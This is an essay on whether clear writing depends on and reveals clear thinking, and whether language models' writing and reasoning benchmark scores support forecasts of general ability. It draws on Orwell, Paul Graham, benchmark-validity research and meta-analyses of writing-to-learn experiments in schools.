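# Thinking well, writing well, and whether writing benchmarks measure general intellectual ability

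## What is claimed about writing, thinking and benchmarks

People have argued for centuries about whether clear prose depends on clear thought, and whether working out an idea on paper improves it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made these questions practical. These programs write fluently, and developers rank them by their scores on fixed sets of tasks. Some observers now take a model's good prose, or its high scores in mathematics and science, as evidence that it will do better than people at intellectual work in general.

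Popular discussion conflates several ideas about writing and thinking. The Hindustan Times article *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)*, from September 2026, equates real writing with thinking. In support, it quotes Emma Smith, an Oxford professor of English, on how people find out what they think by writing it. But her remark is about what writing does for the writer, not what good writing consists of. In *Can AI Think?*, the marketing blogger Penn applies the idea to machines, arguing that good writing probably has good thinking behind it, so by "simple transitive logic" a program that writes well can also think well.

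At least four claims are in play:

- Writing well requires thinking well.
- The act of writing improves thinking.
- A good text is evidence of a good mind behind it.
- A model with high writing or reasoning scores will outperform humans across cognitive tasks.

Any of these claims can be true while the next one down is false. Suppose an engineer finishes a design and then writes a clear report on it. She could not have written the report without understanding the design, but writing it may have taught her nothing. The essayist Paul Graham (2025), who thinks good prose and good ideas usually go together, makes an exception for cases like this, where the ideas are more in the work than in the writing. Joe Cruz, a philosopher at Williams College, has gone further and said that the evidence that writing cultivates thought is thin. Wexler reports his argument in order to rebut it in *Yes, Writing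 Does Advance Thinking*. Even if Cruz is right, good prose would still require good thought.

Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, describes a historian with an archive and two rival explanations of it, who asks a language model for a draft before she has put the problem in her own words. The model will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation, which she then spends her time editing. If writing does improve thinking, she has missed that benefit, and a reader of the finished page cannot tell. In Fourie's companion case, a researcher has good data but writes English slowly. The model saves her most of the extra time and improves her prose without changing her evidence. The blog Inframethodology compares writing to drawing, where a picture of your hand is evidence of how well you see only if you drew it yourself.

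A good text can be sound evidence about its author without supporting a forecast about the author's other abilities. A clear essay on tax law may well show that its author, whether a person or a program, understands tax law, but it doesn't show whether that author could run a laboratory better than the people who do so now. The forecast might also come true even if writing fluent prose takes no thought, because a model could acquire its other abilities separately.

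In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) describe the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, the assumption that whatever uses language well must also think well. They trace it to a habit that works well between people. The sentences we hear in daily life come from speakers with knowledge and goals, so we use them to learn about the speaker. They also describe the reverse mistake of concluding that a model must be a poor model of language because it reasons poorly.

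### Three things people call good writing

The claims are hard to test partly because "good writing" has several meanings. One is correct and fluent language. Mahowald and colleagues call the skill behind it formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. They distinguish it from functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. They illustrate the gap with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it produced grammatical sentences, but one referred to "those characteristics" when the text had mentioned none.

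Clear, well-ordered exposition lets a reader follow the argument without undue effort, and fluent text can fail to do this. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) reports that leading models, compared with paraphrases, overuse rare word sequences, verbs made out of nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses that omit "that", such as "the memo the client sent". These constructions are grammatical but are known to make text harder to read. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversation. The Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that developers increasingly optimise text for mathematics, code and reasoning, where density is useful. Counting constructions cannot establish this hypothesis about training, but it fits what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told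 developers in January 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said the company had put most of its effort on GPT-5.2 into reasoning, coding and similar skills, and conceded that its prose had fallen behind that of the earlier GPT-4.5.

Literary quality, meaning voice, rhythm, surprise and the power to move a reader, is a separate matter. *Infinite midwit*, from the newsletter Experimental History, grants that nobody can fault the models' grammar, semantics or syntax, but still finds their prose lifeless. But in a Villanova University study that the Hindustan Times article describes, participants who did not know which of two stories a machine had written rated the machine's story higher.

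The old claim that good writing requires good thinking is mainly about exposition. Graham limits his version to writing that develops ideas, and excludes textbooks and popular surveys because they describe other people's ideas. The claim that writing improves thinking is also about exposition, but it concerns the work of writing more than the finished text. Wexler argues that writing helps because the writer has to answer questions such as why, how, and what would be an example. Readers use all three qualities to infer a mind from a text, but fluency is the weakest evidence of the three, since a program can have it and little else. The forecast about models depends on which quality a given test measures, since a high mark for moving fiction would be weak evidence of ability in accountancy.

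### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the web. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Parameters are the internal numbers that determine the model's output, and the largest models have billions of them, possibly trillions. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

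Learning to predict text could produce something like thought, though the task sounds too simple, because of what the text contains. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text records the output of human mental work, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning, so a system that predicts the text better also models that output better. Mahowald and colleagues, despite their warnings, also accept that a model can gain a good deal of non-linguistic ability from language alone.

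After this stage, developers tune the model further, often with human ratings of its answers, and this changes its style. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, argues that critics mistake the bland prose of tuned chatbots for the limit of what the underlying models can write. If so, writing scores may understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If asked which of two loans is cheaper, it might first write out the interest on each and check the sums. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Developers usually train this behaviour on problems with checkable answers and reward the model for getting the answer right, which doesn't specifically encourage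 good prose.

Models therefore do much of their visible reasoning in words, which makes them awkward to test. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still compose music or play chess, so researchers can study their thinking without language. No such test exists for a language model, and *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on interpreting these systems, concludes that attempts to assess models' thought confound it with their language.

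### Benchmarks, correlations and the general factor

Developers use benchmarks to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task combined with a metric, which together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one. GSM8K is a reasoning benchmark, meaning a fixed set of problems with checkable answers. A writing benchmark is a fixed set of writing tasks whose outputs are scored to rank models. A short story has no answer key, so the score has to come from human readers or from an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models.

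A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for one that is harder to measure. For example, the number of correct answers stands for mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, though this evidence could be as slight as a suggestion that the design captured what users want.

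Much of the evidence on how writing scores relate to other scores consists of rank correlations. A rank correlation measures, from -1 to 1, how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. Zero means no relation and 1 means identical order. Suppose ten models, A to J, finish in alphabetical order on a reasoning benchmark. The table gives one possible order on a writing benchmark for each of three correlations, rounded to one decimal place.

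| Rank correlation | Order on the writing benchmark | Pairs of models in the same order on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | B C A E F D H I G J | 39 of 45 |
| 0.6 | D A F B H C J E G I | 33 of 45 |
| 0.3 | E A H C J B D I F G | 28 of 45 |

Shuffling the models at random would put about half the pairs, 22 or 23, in the same order. So a correlation of 0.3 is barely better than guessing for deciding which of two models writes better, and even at 0.6 the best writer in this example came fourth in reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. It cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so including models from many years raises the correlation.

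Psychologists have long studied correlations of this kind in people. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and visual puzzles. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explained it. The general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores on many tests. It describes how people differ from one another, and where it is strong, a person's score on one test helps predict their scores on the others.

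Models show a similar pattern. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites work by Ilić and Gignac that found a positive manifold and a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. It is less clear what this factor represents. Kearns argues that it largely tracks model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Model size is a design choice with no counterpart in human test-takers, so it would be hasty to interpret the general factor in models the way psychologists interpret it in people.

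### From a text to a forecast

The argument from a well-written page to the conclusion that a model will beat people at other work has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

A benchmark's score has to reflect the quality of the text, which is nearly automatic for a mathematics problem but not for fiction. *I Can't Believe LLMs Still Can't Write Drama*, a study of eight leading models continuing drama scripts, found no significant agreement between human and LLM judges on two of five dimensions of quality. The models' ranking also varied by dimension, with GPT-5.2 first for narrative efficiency and fourth for emotional depth.

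The score then has to reflect an ability, but a model can score well for other reasons. The test items may have been in its training data, or they may be easier than they look. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Success there would not predict success with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

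The ability must also carry over to other tasks. Reynolds observes that a model which passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general capability, or several narrow ones that depend on familiar formats and short tasks. Both hypotheses fit all of these scores and differ only in what they predict for other kinds of task, so adding a fifth subject of the same sort will not distinguish between them. Evidence that scores rise and fall together across subjects is better than a longer list of subjects, but it also covers only the models and tests in the sample.

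Finally, correlations between models' scores can't show how models compare with humans. Two benchmarks could rank a hundred models identically even if every model beat people on the first and lost to them on the second. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives an example from image recognition in which scores changed but the ranking didn't. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. A claim that models outperform humans requires testing people on the same tasks, and Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in only 32.4% of the articles they reviewed.

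Good evidence for every step of an argument may still not support its conclusion. Reynolds's central point is that the conclusion of one study has to be the starting point of the next, and often the two only share a word. One experiment might establish that LLM judges agree with readers about short stories, and another that students who write better essays get better degrees. Even if both are right about "writing quality", they give no reason to expect a model with a high fiction score to do well at a graduate's job.

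## Arguments that clear writing depends on clear thinking

People who argue that clear writing depends on clear thinking usually draw on their own experience of writing or on examples of other people's bad prose. Their arguments don't all support the same conclusion. Some are about how writing affects the writer's ideas, and others are about what a reader can infer from the text.

### Orwell on slovenly language

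George Orwell, in *Politics and the English Language* (1946), argued that bad prose and bad thought cause each other. He compared the decline of English to a man who drinks because he feels he is a failure, and then fails more completely because he drinks. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Foolish thinking makes a writer's language ugly and inaccurate.
2. Slovenly language in turn makes it easier to have foolish thoughts.
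3. Much slovenly language is habit, which spreads by imitation, and anyone willing to take the trouble can drop it.
4. Writers who drop these habits will therefore think more clearly.

Few people would dispute that muddled thinking produces muddled prose. The claim that muddled prose also muddles thinking needs more support. Orwell attributes this effect to ready-made phrases. A writer in a hurry saves effort by stringing them together, but he never has to decide what he means, so his meaning can stay vague even to himself. As evidence, Orwell cites mixed metaphors such as "the Fascist octopus has sung its swan song", which a writer could not produce while picturing an octopus.

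To show what this style loses, Orwell rewrote the verse from Ecclesiastes in which the race is not to the swift nor bread to the wise. The original has 49 words and 60 syllables, while his parody has 38 words and 90 syllables. The parody replaces the race, the battle and the bread with "success or failure in competitive activities". A reader could dispute the original by naming races that the swift won, but would find it hard to dispute the parody. Orwell wanted writers to ask themselves questions about every sentence, starting with what they were trying to say.

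Orwell also blamed insincerity, which can make prose vague even when the thought behind it is clear. He imagined a professor who defends Stalin's killings with talk of "a certain curtailment of the right to political opposition". The professor may know exactly what he is defending and choose vague words to hide it. Orwell thought that such phrases partly hide the meaning from the speaker too. That may be true of a tired party speaker repeating slogans, but a reader can't tell from the prose alone which of the two men wrote it.

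Orwell gave no example of anyone whose thinking improved after they cleaned up their style. He guessed that German, Russian and Italian had deteriorated under dictatorship, but admitted he didn't know enough to check. He also admitted that his own essay commits the faults he attacked, which suggests that a person can think clearly despite using a few stale phrases.

### Finding out what you think

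Many writers say that they find out what they think by putting it into words. They often quote a line usually credited to the novelist E. M. Forster: "How can I tell what I think till I see what I say?" Garson O'Toole (2023) traced its history in *Unsourced quotation*. In 1926 the political scientist Graham Wallas attributed a nearly identical line to a little girl who had been told to be sure of her meaning before she spoke. In 1927 Forster told an anecdote in which an old lady says the line after her nieces accuse her of being illogical.

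Forster was at least half joking, although Nicholas Royle, in his *Introduction* to a study of the novelist, treats the line as central to Forster's work. Both anecdotes are also about speaking. Thackeray had made the claim about writing in an 1852 novel, where he wrote that a man has a thousand thoughts he does not know about until he takes up his pen (Conversable Economist, *I Don't Know So Well What I Think Until I See What I Say*, 2018).

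In *Writing is thinking*, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues that before writing, a person has only a hunch that a topic contains something interesting. Thousands of different statements would fit that hunch, and many of them contradict one another. By writing, the person finds out which of them he can defend, and some turn out to be two ideas stuck together or no idea at all. Someone who has a language model write up "my idea" therefore receives one statement out of thousands, and cannot know whether it is the one he would have reached.

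Dictation is an obvious difficulty for this argument, since Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* and Henry James dictated his late novels. O'Sullivan replies that an author who dictates still forms, hears and revises his own sentences, and that James's style changed when he began to dictate. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that writing isn't special, because people also compose in their own words in conversation. O'Sullivan also claims that the thinking is never complete before the words are found, which is an overstatement, since an engineer can finish a design before writing it up.

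The evidence for discovery through writing is mostly testimony. Alan Dix's *Externalisation* (2008) describes a doctoral student who felt, after drafting her thesis, that she could see her work for the first time. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Drafting a thesis also means going back over years of results, which might have had the same effect without any prose. It would take experiments to separate these explanations. The testimony also comes largely from professional writers, who are most likely to find that writing suits them.

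Not all writing involves discovery, either. Johan Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, cites a distinction that the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia drew in 1987 between "knowledge telling", in which writers record ideas they already have, and "knowledge transforming", in which writing changes what they understand. O'Sullivan agrees, and says that people write grant applications without really thinking and would struggle to defend a single sentence of them.

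When writing does lead to discovery, it benefits the writer regardless of the quality of the text. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), calls the policy memos he assigns to students "gym tasks, not work tasks". Nobody needs the memos, and he assigns them because writing them exercises the students' thinking. Writing a clumsy memo might help a student as much as writing an elegant one, so the discovery argument gives readers little reason to judge the thinking by the polish of the prose.

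### Seeing the gaps

Writing may also help because mistakes are easier to see on a page. The columnist Bret Stephens argued this in the *New York Times* in 2026. According to the investor Brad Feld's summary in *AI writing 2400 years old* (2026), writers have to put a half-formed idea into grammatical, coherent sentences, and other people can then inspect it.

A speaker can think less clearly than a writer and still get by, because tone and gesture carry listeners over a missing step and nobody can easily check what he said a minute ago against what he is saying now. A historian who writes a sentence about the causes of a war has to decide who acted and why, and can reread it the next morning. *Good writing*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Graham's essay, quotes an older remark of his that having good ideas is a much bigger part of writing well than of speaking well.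 Fourie reports a bolder claim by the economist Deirdre McCloskey, that writers discover the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find a flaw in its foundations as they do.

This only works if the prose is plain enough for the gap to show. Orwell set the same condition when he promised that a writer who gives up political jargon will notice his own stupid remarks. Fluent prose can hide the gap. Fourie warns that a machine's draft contains few visible mistakes to slow a reader down, while its central error may be a premise stated as certain.

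The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which King Thamus objects that writing will give people the appearance of wisdom without the reality. The exposure argument also leaves out an advantage of conversation, which is that a listener who doesn't follow can interrupt and ask, while someone writing alone has to notice the gap without help.

### Graham on sound and sense

Graham thinks that working on how sentences sound improves the ideas in them, so prose that sounds good is more likely to be right. By "right" he means that the ideas are true, and that the writer has drawn the conclusions that matter most and developed each in appropriate detail.

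In "Good Writing", Paul Graham reports that however hard he pushes, he never has to choose between the sentence that sounds best and the one that best expresses the idea. He argues that if the two qualities were unrelated, improving one would eventually mean sacrificing the other. This doesn't follow. A car's colour and speed are his own example of unrelated qualities, and a manufacturer can choose the best paint and the fastest engine together because neither choice limits the other. Likewise, if many sentences express an idea equally well, a writer can pick the one that sounds best.

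Graham's account of how the improvement happens is more persuasive. While laying out his first book, he sometimes had to rewrite a section because it ran one line over the page. The constraint was arbitrary, yet he always preferred the new version. He compares this to shaking a bin of objects, which pack more tightly because gravity won't let them loosen. He argues that writers likewise won't make a passage less true when they rewrite it, so any change in the ideas has to be an improvement.

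Graham also points out that the writer is the first reader. He rereads some parts of an essay 50 or 100 times, and the more smoothly a passage reads, the more easily he notices a wrong idea in it. In a note he describes a paragraph that annoyed him because it repeated several phrases from the one before. After fixing it, he found that a problem in the ideas had caused the repetition.

The comparison with gravity is weak in one respect, because gravity acts on every object in the bin, whereas a writer protects only the truths he can recognise. An editor shortening a medicine leaflet might cut the exception that made it accurate, and prefer the result. *Good writing* accepts that polishing sentences sometimes improves ideas, but asks how often, by how much, and whether spending the same time directly on the ideas would do more good. It also asks for case studies. The closest Graham comes to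 one is the paragraph with the repeated phrases.

Graham's claim covers only writing that develops ideas, and even there he has to account for liars. He says a skilled liar can write something beautiful and false, but has to begin by almost believing it, and then reasons from the falsehood as an honest writer would reason from a truth. His example is someone who assumes that a country has a fixed number of jobs and concludes that immigrants are taking them. Graham therefore claims only that good prose is more likely to be internally consistent.

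He adds that consistency and truth converge if the writer is honest. But many people honestly believe that the number of jobs is fixed, and polishing an essay on immigration could make their argument smoother without correcting that belief.

### Writing as part of the thinking

Orwell and Graham treat thought and prose as separate things that affect each other. The philosopher Richard Menary rejects that separation in *Writing as Thinking* (2007). He argues that people complete some complex mental tasks by coordinating the brain, the body and written sentences, so making and rearranging the sentences is part of the thinking. Long multiplication illustrates the idea, since most people can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. It would be odd to say that the written figures merely record thinking done elsewhere.

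Even if Menary is right that writing is sometimes literally thinking, it doesn't follow that good prose measures good thought. A page of crossings-out might be part of brilliant reasoning, and the clean copy that readers see might add nothing to that reasoning.

Menary's view also leaves room for thinking with a machine, which O'Sullivan tries to rule out. He discusses a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, whose notebook is reliable enough to count as part of his mind. O'Sullivan says the notebook holds what Otto has already worked through, while a language model works things through for the writer.

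How much thinking a writer does when using AI depends on how they use it. In *Writing with AI* (2026), the publisher Tim O'Reilly describes giving Claude a 300-word prompt and getting back a 660-word draft. He turned this into an essay of about 3,000 words, of which he thinks 40 or 50 were Claude's. Claude also suggested that he respond to an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, which O'Reilly had read but forgotten. He thinks this process probably took him considerably longer than writing unaided. If rearranging written sentences is a form of thinking, O'Reilly still did a lot of thinking while using Claude.

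Chiang had argued that art results from many choices, with about 10,000 in a 10,000-word story and about 100 in a 100-word prompt. O'Reilly answers that authors also make choices "in the inner life" before writing. Bob Dylan said he wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" in ten minutes, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for five years, and both songs are masterpieces. This defends short prompts but weakens the slogan that writing is thinking, since Dylan must have done most of his thinking before those ten minutes. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in his own post titled *Writing with AI*, replies that people who write with AI produce something different from what they would write without it, much as a photograph differs from a painting.

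Fourie opens his paper with a line from the literary critic Northrop Frye, who wrote in 1957 that discursive writing is "a direct verbal imitation of thought". Graham similarly describes an essay as a cleaned-up train of thought, just as dialogue is cleaned-up conversation. The comparison also weakens his argument, because novelists write dialogue for conversations that nobody had, and an author can likewise set out a chain of reasoning that nobody followed. O'Sullivan makes this complaint about machine prose. Readers assume that a transition or a well-chosen example reflects a decision, and they credit the author with having weighed the alternatives.

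Fourie himself thinks that writing can contribute to thinking without being the same thing. He divides writing into seven tasks, including putting settled content into grammatical form, making a vague idea explicit, criticising a draft and deciding which claims the evidence supports. An author can often hand over the grammar without loss, but much of the learning happens in making a vague idea explicit. McCloskey would object that composing and judging are not separate activities. Fourie admits that he can't fully answer her, and that the two are hardest to separate when the argument is original and the evidence unsettled.

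Laura Entis reaches a similar view in *In Defense of AI Writing* (2026) by looking at individual people. She points out that some people have something compelling to say but write badly, while some great writers have little to say. Her example is a colleague at the media company Every who has AI write most of his articles, then revises sections and changes the structure. One of these articles is among his most popular there. Its popularity is poor evidence that its ideas were good, but a reader who credited him with the sentences as well as the ideas would have been wrong about the sentences.

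### Reasoning back from the page

If these arguments are right, clear prose is evidence of clear thought, but not proof, because muddled thought only tends to produce muddled prose. Suppose that 90 out of 100 essay writers are muddled about their subject and 10 understand it. If four in five of the muddled writers produce muddled prose, and half of those who understand the subject write clearly, there will be 23 clear essays, 18 of them by muddled writers. A clear essay would then raise the chance that its writer understands the subject from 10% to about 22%, but a reader who treated it as proof would be wrong more often than right.

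Graham says we can't safely conclude that beautiful writing is true, but we can usually conclude that the ideas in clumsy writing are wrong. In the example, that second conclusion would be correct for 72 of the 77 muddled essays, though mainly because so many of the writers were muddled thinkers. The inference depends on people with good ideas usually writing well, and there are famous exceptions. Readers have long complained about the prose of Kant and Hegel, who were certainly writing to develop ideas. Fourie's researcher has good data but writes English slowly, and reviewers still complain about her language, which reflects her English rather than the quality of her ideas.

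Penn's case for machine thought needs a much firmer connection than a tendency. Penn argues roughly as follows:

1. Good writing requires good thinking.
2. Not everyone thinks alike, so good writing is a sign of good thinking whoever the thinker is.
3. Generative AI, with suitable prompts, writes well.
4. Generative AI can therefore think well.

As evidence that AI writes well, Penn cites models that passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, and trials in which people preferred AI's output. He also mentions the success of *Fifty Shades of Grey*. He uses "good" to mean something close to "popular". Graham also connects good writing with good thinking, but by good writing he means prose that develops ideas well, and a text can easily meet Penn's standard without doing that.

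Penn's premise that good writing is a sign of good thinking "whoever the thinker is" is more problematic. People think in different ways, but the claim is based on experience with human writers. It assumes that a program has to think in order to write well, which is the point in dispute. If a program can write well without thinking, its good writing is not evidence of good thinking.

Even if muddled thought always produced muddled prose, clear prose would not prove that the thought behind it was clear. It would show only that there was no muddled thought, which would also be the case if there were no thought at all. We can normally ignore that possibility with a human author, but not with a program.

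Penn's conclusion may still be true. O'Sullivan says that when a model does the writing, the result is only "the performance of thinking", but his argument is about what the human author missed, so it can't show what happened inside the model.

Whether the older arguments apply to a language model depends on the process each describes. O'Sullivan's discovery argument depends on a writer having a hunch and looking for words to fit it. Graham's depends on a reader feeling that a sentence is wrong and being unable to leave it. A program that predicts the next token has no obvious equivalent of the hunch or the discomfort. But it does work from its own earlier words, and a reasoning model can write out a step and then correct it, which is somewhat like rereading a draft.

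Orwell's account of ready-made phrases seems to fit language models best, since they learn which words usually follow which. But he expected people who wrote that way to produce stale, vague prose. When a model writes something fresh and exact, his account doesn't explain how, and thought remains one possible explanation.

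## Experiments on whether writing improves people's thinking

Researchers can test whether writing itself helps, and not just the time spent on a subject, by giving similar people the same material and the same amount of time but having only some of them write. The expected result depends on how writing is supposed to help, which psychologists have disagreed about.

### How writing could change the writer's mind

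Suppose a sixteen-year-old has half an hour to write a paragraph for her town council on whether local buses should be free.

Linda Flower and John Hayes based their 1981 model of writing on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. They divided writing into planning, translating and reviewing. In planning, the writer gathers ideas, orders them and sets goals. Translating means turning the ideas into sentences, and reviewing means evaluating and revising the result. Writers switch between the three constantly, and what Flower and Hayes called a monitor controls the switching.

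The student plans to argue that free buses would reduce traffic and to reassure councillors who worry about the cost. She writes "Free buses would take cars off the road." When she reviews the sentence, she notices that the new passengers might be people who now walk. She hadn't considered this before, so she goes back to planning. In this model, writing changes her thinking when she finds a problem while reviewing and changes her goals to deal with it.

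Thinking aloud captures only what writers notice themselves doing, and they notice very little about how they form a sentence. Hayes also changed his mind about the model. His *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* explains why he later removed the monitor, planning and reviewing from it, and added motivation and transcription, the work of getting words onto the page.

Bereiter and Scardamalia's distinction between telling what you know and transforming it helps explain why so much writing teaches the writer nothing. Suppose a student is asked to write an argument about buses. If she is only telling what she knows, she takes "buses" and "argument" as cues and writes down the first suitable thing she remembers, which reminds her of another. She might write that buses are good for the environment, that old people need them, and that tickets are expensive, then stop when she runs out of ideas. Her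 paragraph may be clear and correct, but she hasn't learned anything by writing it.

A student who is transforming her knowledge thinks at the same time about what is true and how to present it to her readers. She wants to tell the councillors that the scheme would pay for itself, but she can't honestly write that until she works out what would replace the lost fares. Trying to persuade them has led her to a question about the buses, and answering it may change her mind about the scheme.

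David Galbraith, a psychologist who studies discovery through writing, puts more emphasis on drafting itself. In his account, people don't store most of what they know about a topic as ready-made sentences, so any sentence they write expresses only part of it. The student might start without a plan and write that free buses would help people who can't afford a car. That seems slightly wrong to her, because those people already take the bus, so she next writes about an aunt who waits forty minutes for a bus. By the end she has found that she cares more about how often the buses run than about what they cost, which she might not have discovered if she had worked from a detailed outline.

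If Bereiter and Scardamalia are right, assignments that make pupils question what they know should help more than those that make them record it. If Galbraith is right, a rough draft could help a pupil as much as a polished essay, and planning everything in advance could do harm.

### Experiments in schools

Most of the experiments test "writing to learn", in which a teacher adds writing to lessons in a subject such as biology or mathematics. Researchers then test the pupils on that subject and compare their scores with those of pupils whose lessons didn't include the added writing. Results vary a lot between classrooms, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They express each result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread.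 If the standard deviation is 15 marks, an effect size of 0.30 means a difference of 4.5 marks.

Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement*, pooled results from 48 school programmes and found that writing could have a small positive effect on achievement. The effect was larger in longer programmes and in those that used metacognitive prompts, questions that make pupils reflect on their own understanding, such as "What still confuses you about this?" It was smaller in grades 6 to 8, when pupils are about 11 to 14, and when individual assignments were longer.

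Sixteen years later, a stricter review, *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Steve Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020), pooled 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. It excluded studies that lost more than a fifth of their pupils, and studies in which the two groups covered different content or had different amounts of teaching time. Unequal teaching time could distort the results, because an extra hour on photosynthesis would probably help pupils whether or not they spent it writing.

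Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review for teachers by a research group in Munich, reports an average effect of 0.30 across 56 studies of 6,235 pupils, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.41. According to the review, this effect is higher than the average in earlier meta-analyses, including the one from 2004.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, compared with pupils who did no extra writing. If you picked one pupil from each group at random, the one who had done the extra writing would have the higher score about 58% of the time. That gain is worth having because the writing costs a school almost nothing, but it is much too small for anyone to work out from the scores which pupils had done it.

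Graham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between school subjects, age groups, kinds of writing or kinds of test. But the averages for different groups of studies were often far apart in the figures that Clearing House Unterricht published alongside its review. The last column of the table converts each effect into the percentile that an average pupil would reach among pupils who wrote less or not at all.

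| Group of studies | Number of studies | Effect size | Percentile reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive prompts | 30 | 0.40 | 66th |
| No metacognitive prompts | 25 | 0.15 | 56th |
| Pupils analysed or interpreted | 38 | 0.36 | 64th |
| Pupils recorded information | 17 | 0.18 | 57th |
| Test of applying knowledge | 17 | 0.45 | 67th |
| Test of knowledge alone | 7 | 0.24 | 59th |
| Open-ended test questions | 13 | 0.38 | 65th |
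| Multiple-choice test questions | 15 | 0.10 | 54th |
| True experiments | 31 | 0.21 | 58th |
| Quasi-experiments | 25 | 0.42 | 66th |

The lack of significant differences is weak support for Clearing House Unterricht's suggestion that the benefit is much the same everywhere, because a comparison between 17 studies and 38 can easily miss a real difference. According to the review, a larger set of studies might find some differences. However, the researchers made more than twenty such comparisons, so a few large gaps would probably appear by chance.

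The gap for metacognitive prompts is the most believable, because the 2004 meta-analysis found it too. The two reviews can't have shared many studies, since the later one covered work from 1998 onwards. The gap also fits Bereiter and Scardamalia's account, in which pupils gain little by writing down what they already know. But it raises doubt about how much of the benefit comes from writing. If a teacher asked "What still confuses you?", pupils who had to answer aloud might learn as much as those who wrote.

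The last two rows compare true experiments with quasi-experiments. In a true experiment, researchers choose at random who writes. In a quasi-experiment, they compare groups that already exist, such as two classes, and the class that writes may have a more enthusiastic teacher. The effect in the true experiments was only half as large as in the quasi-experiments, so 0.21 is probably a safer estimate than the average of 0.30.

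Clearing House Unterricht describes a study by Hand, Hohenshell and Prain (2004) of 73 pupils in four tenth-grade biology classes. All the pupils wrote a 500-word textbook article explaining biotechnology to younger students. Two classes then wrote a short newspaper article developing the same ideas, while the other two spent the time on ordinary work such as copying from the board or filling in worksheets. The groups did equally well on a test after the first article. After the second, the classes that had written it scored 0.70 standard deviations higher than the others, and eight weeks later they scored 1.09 standard deviations higher.

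The lead lasted for two months, which is impressive. But copying from the board is a weak comparison, and with two classes in each group, one good teacher or one disruptive pupil could account for part of the difference. The study shows that explaining biotechnology twice works better than explaining it once and then copying. Pupils who explained it to a partner the second time might have done just as well.

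Some of the benefit may also come from the teacher. In the talk *Writing to learn or learning to write?*, Reinhart (2025), a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gives three ways an assignment can help students learn. It forces them to organise their ideas, it shows the instructor what they have misunderstood, and it gives the instructor something to comment on. Only the first would help someone writing alone. The pupils in the biotechnology study received feedback on their articles, so we can't tell from their results how much each of the three contributed.

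### From school subjects to reasoning

Better marks in a subject such as biology don't show that pupils think better in general. The 2004 meta-analysis used outcomes such as final grades and scores on exams, quizzes or tests, according to notes on its data from Quantargo, a data-science site. Graham and colleagues excluded letter grades, but their tests also covered the subject that pupils had been studying. Pupils who wrote did well at applying what they had learned, which is closer to reasoning than recall is. In the 11 studies where the test was only loosely tied to the lessons, the effect was 0.31, about the same as in the rest. But a pupil who can apply what she wrote about electric circuits to a new circuit may be no better at judging an argument about free buses.

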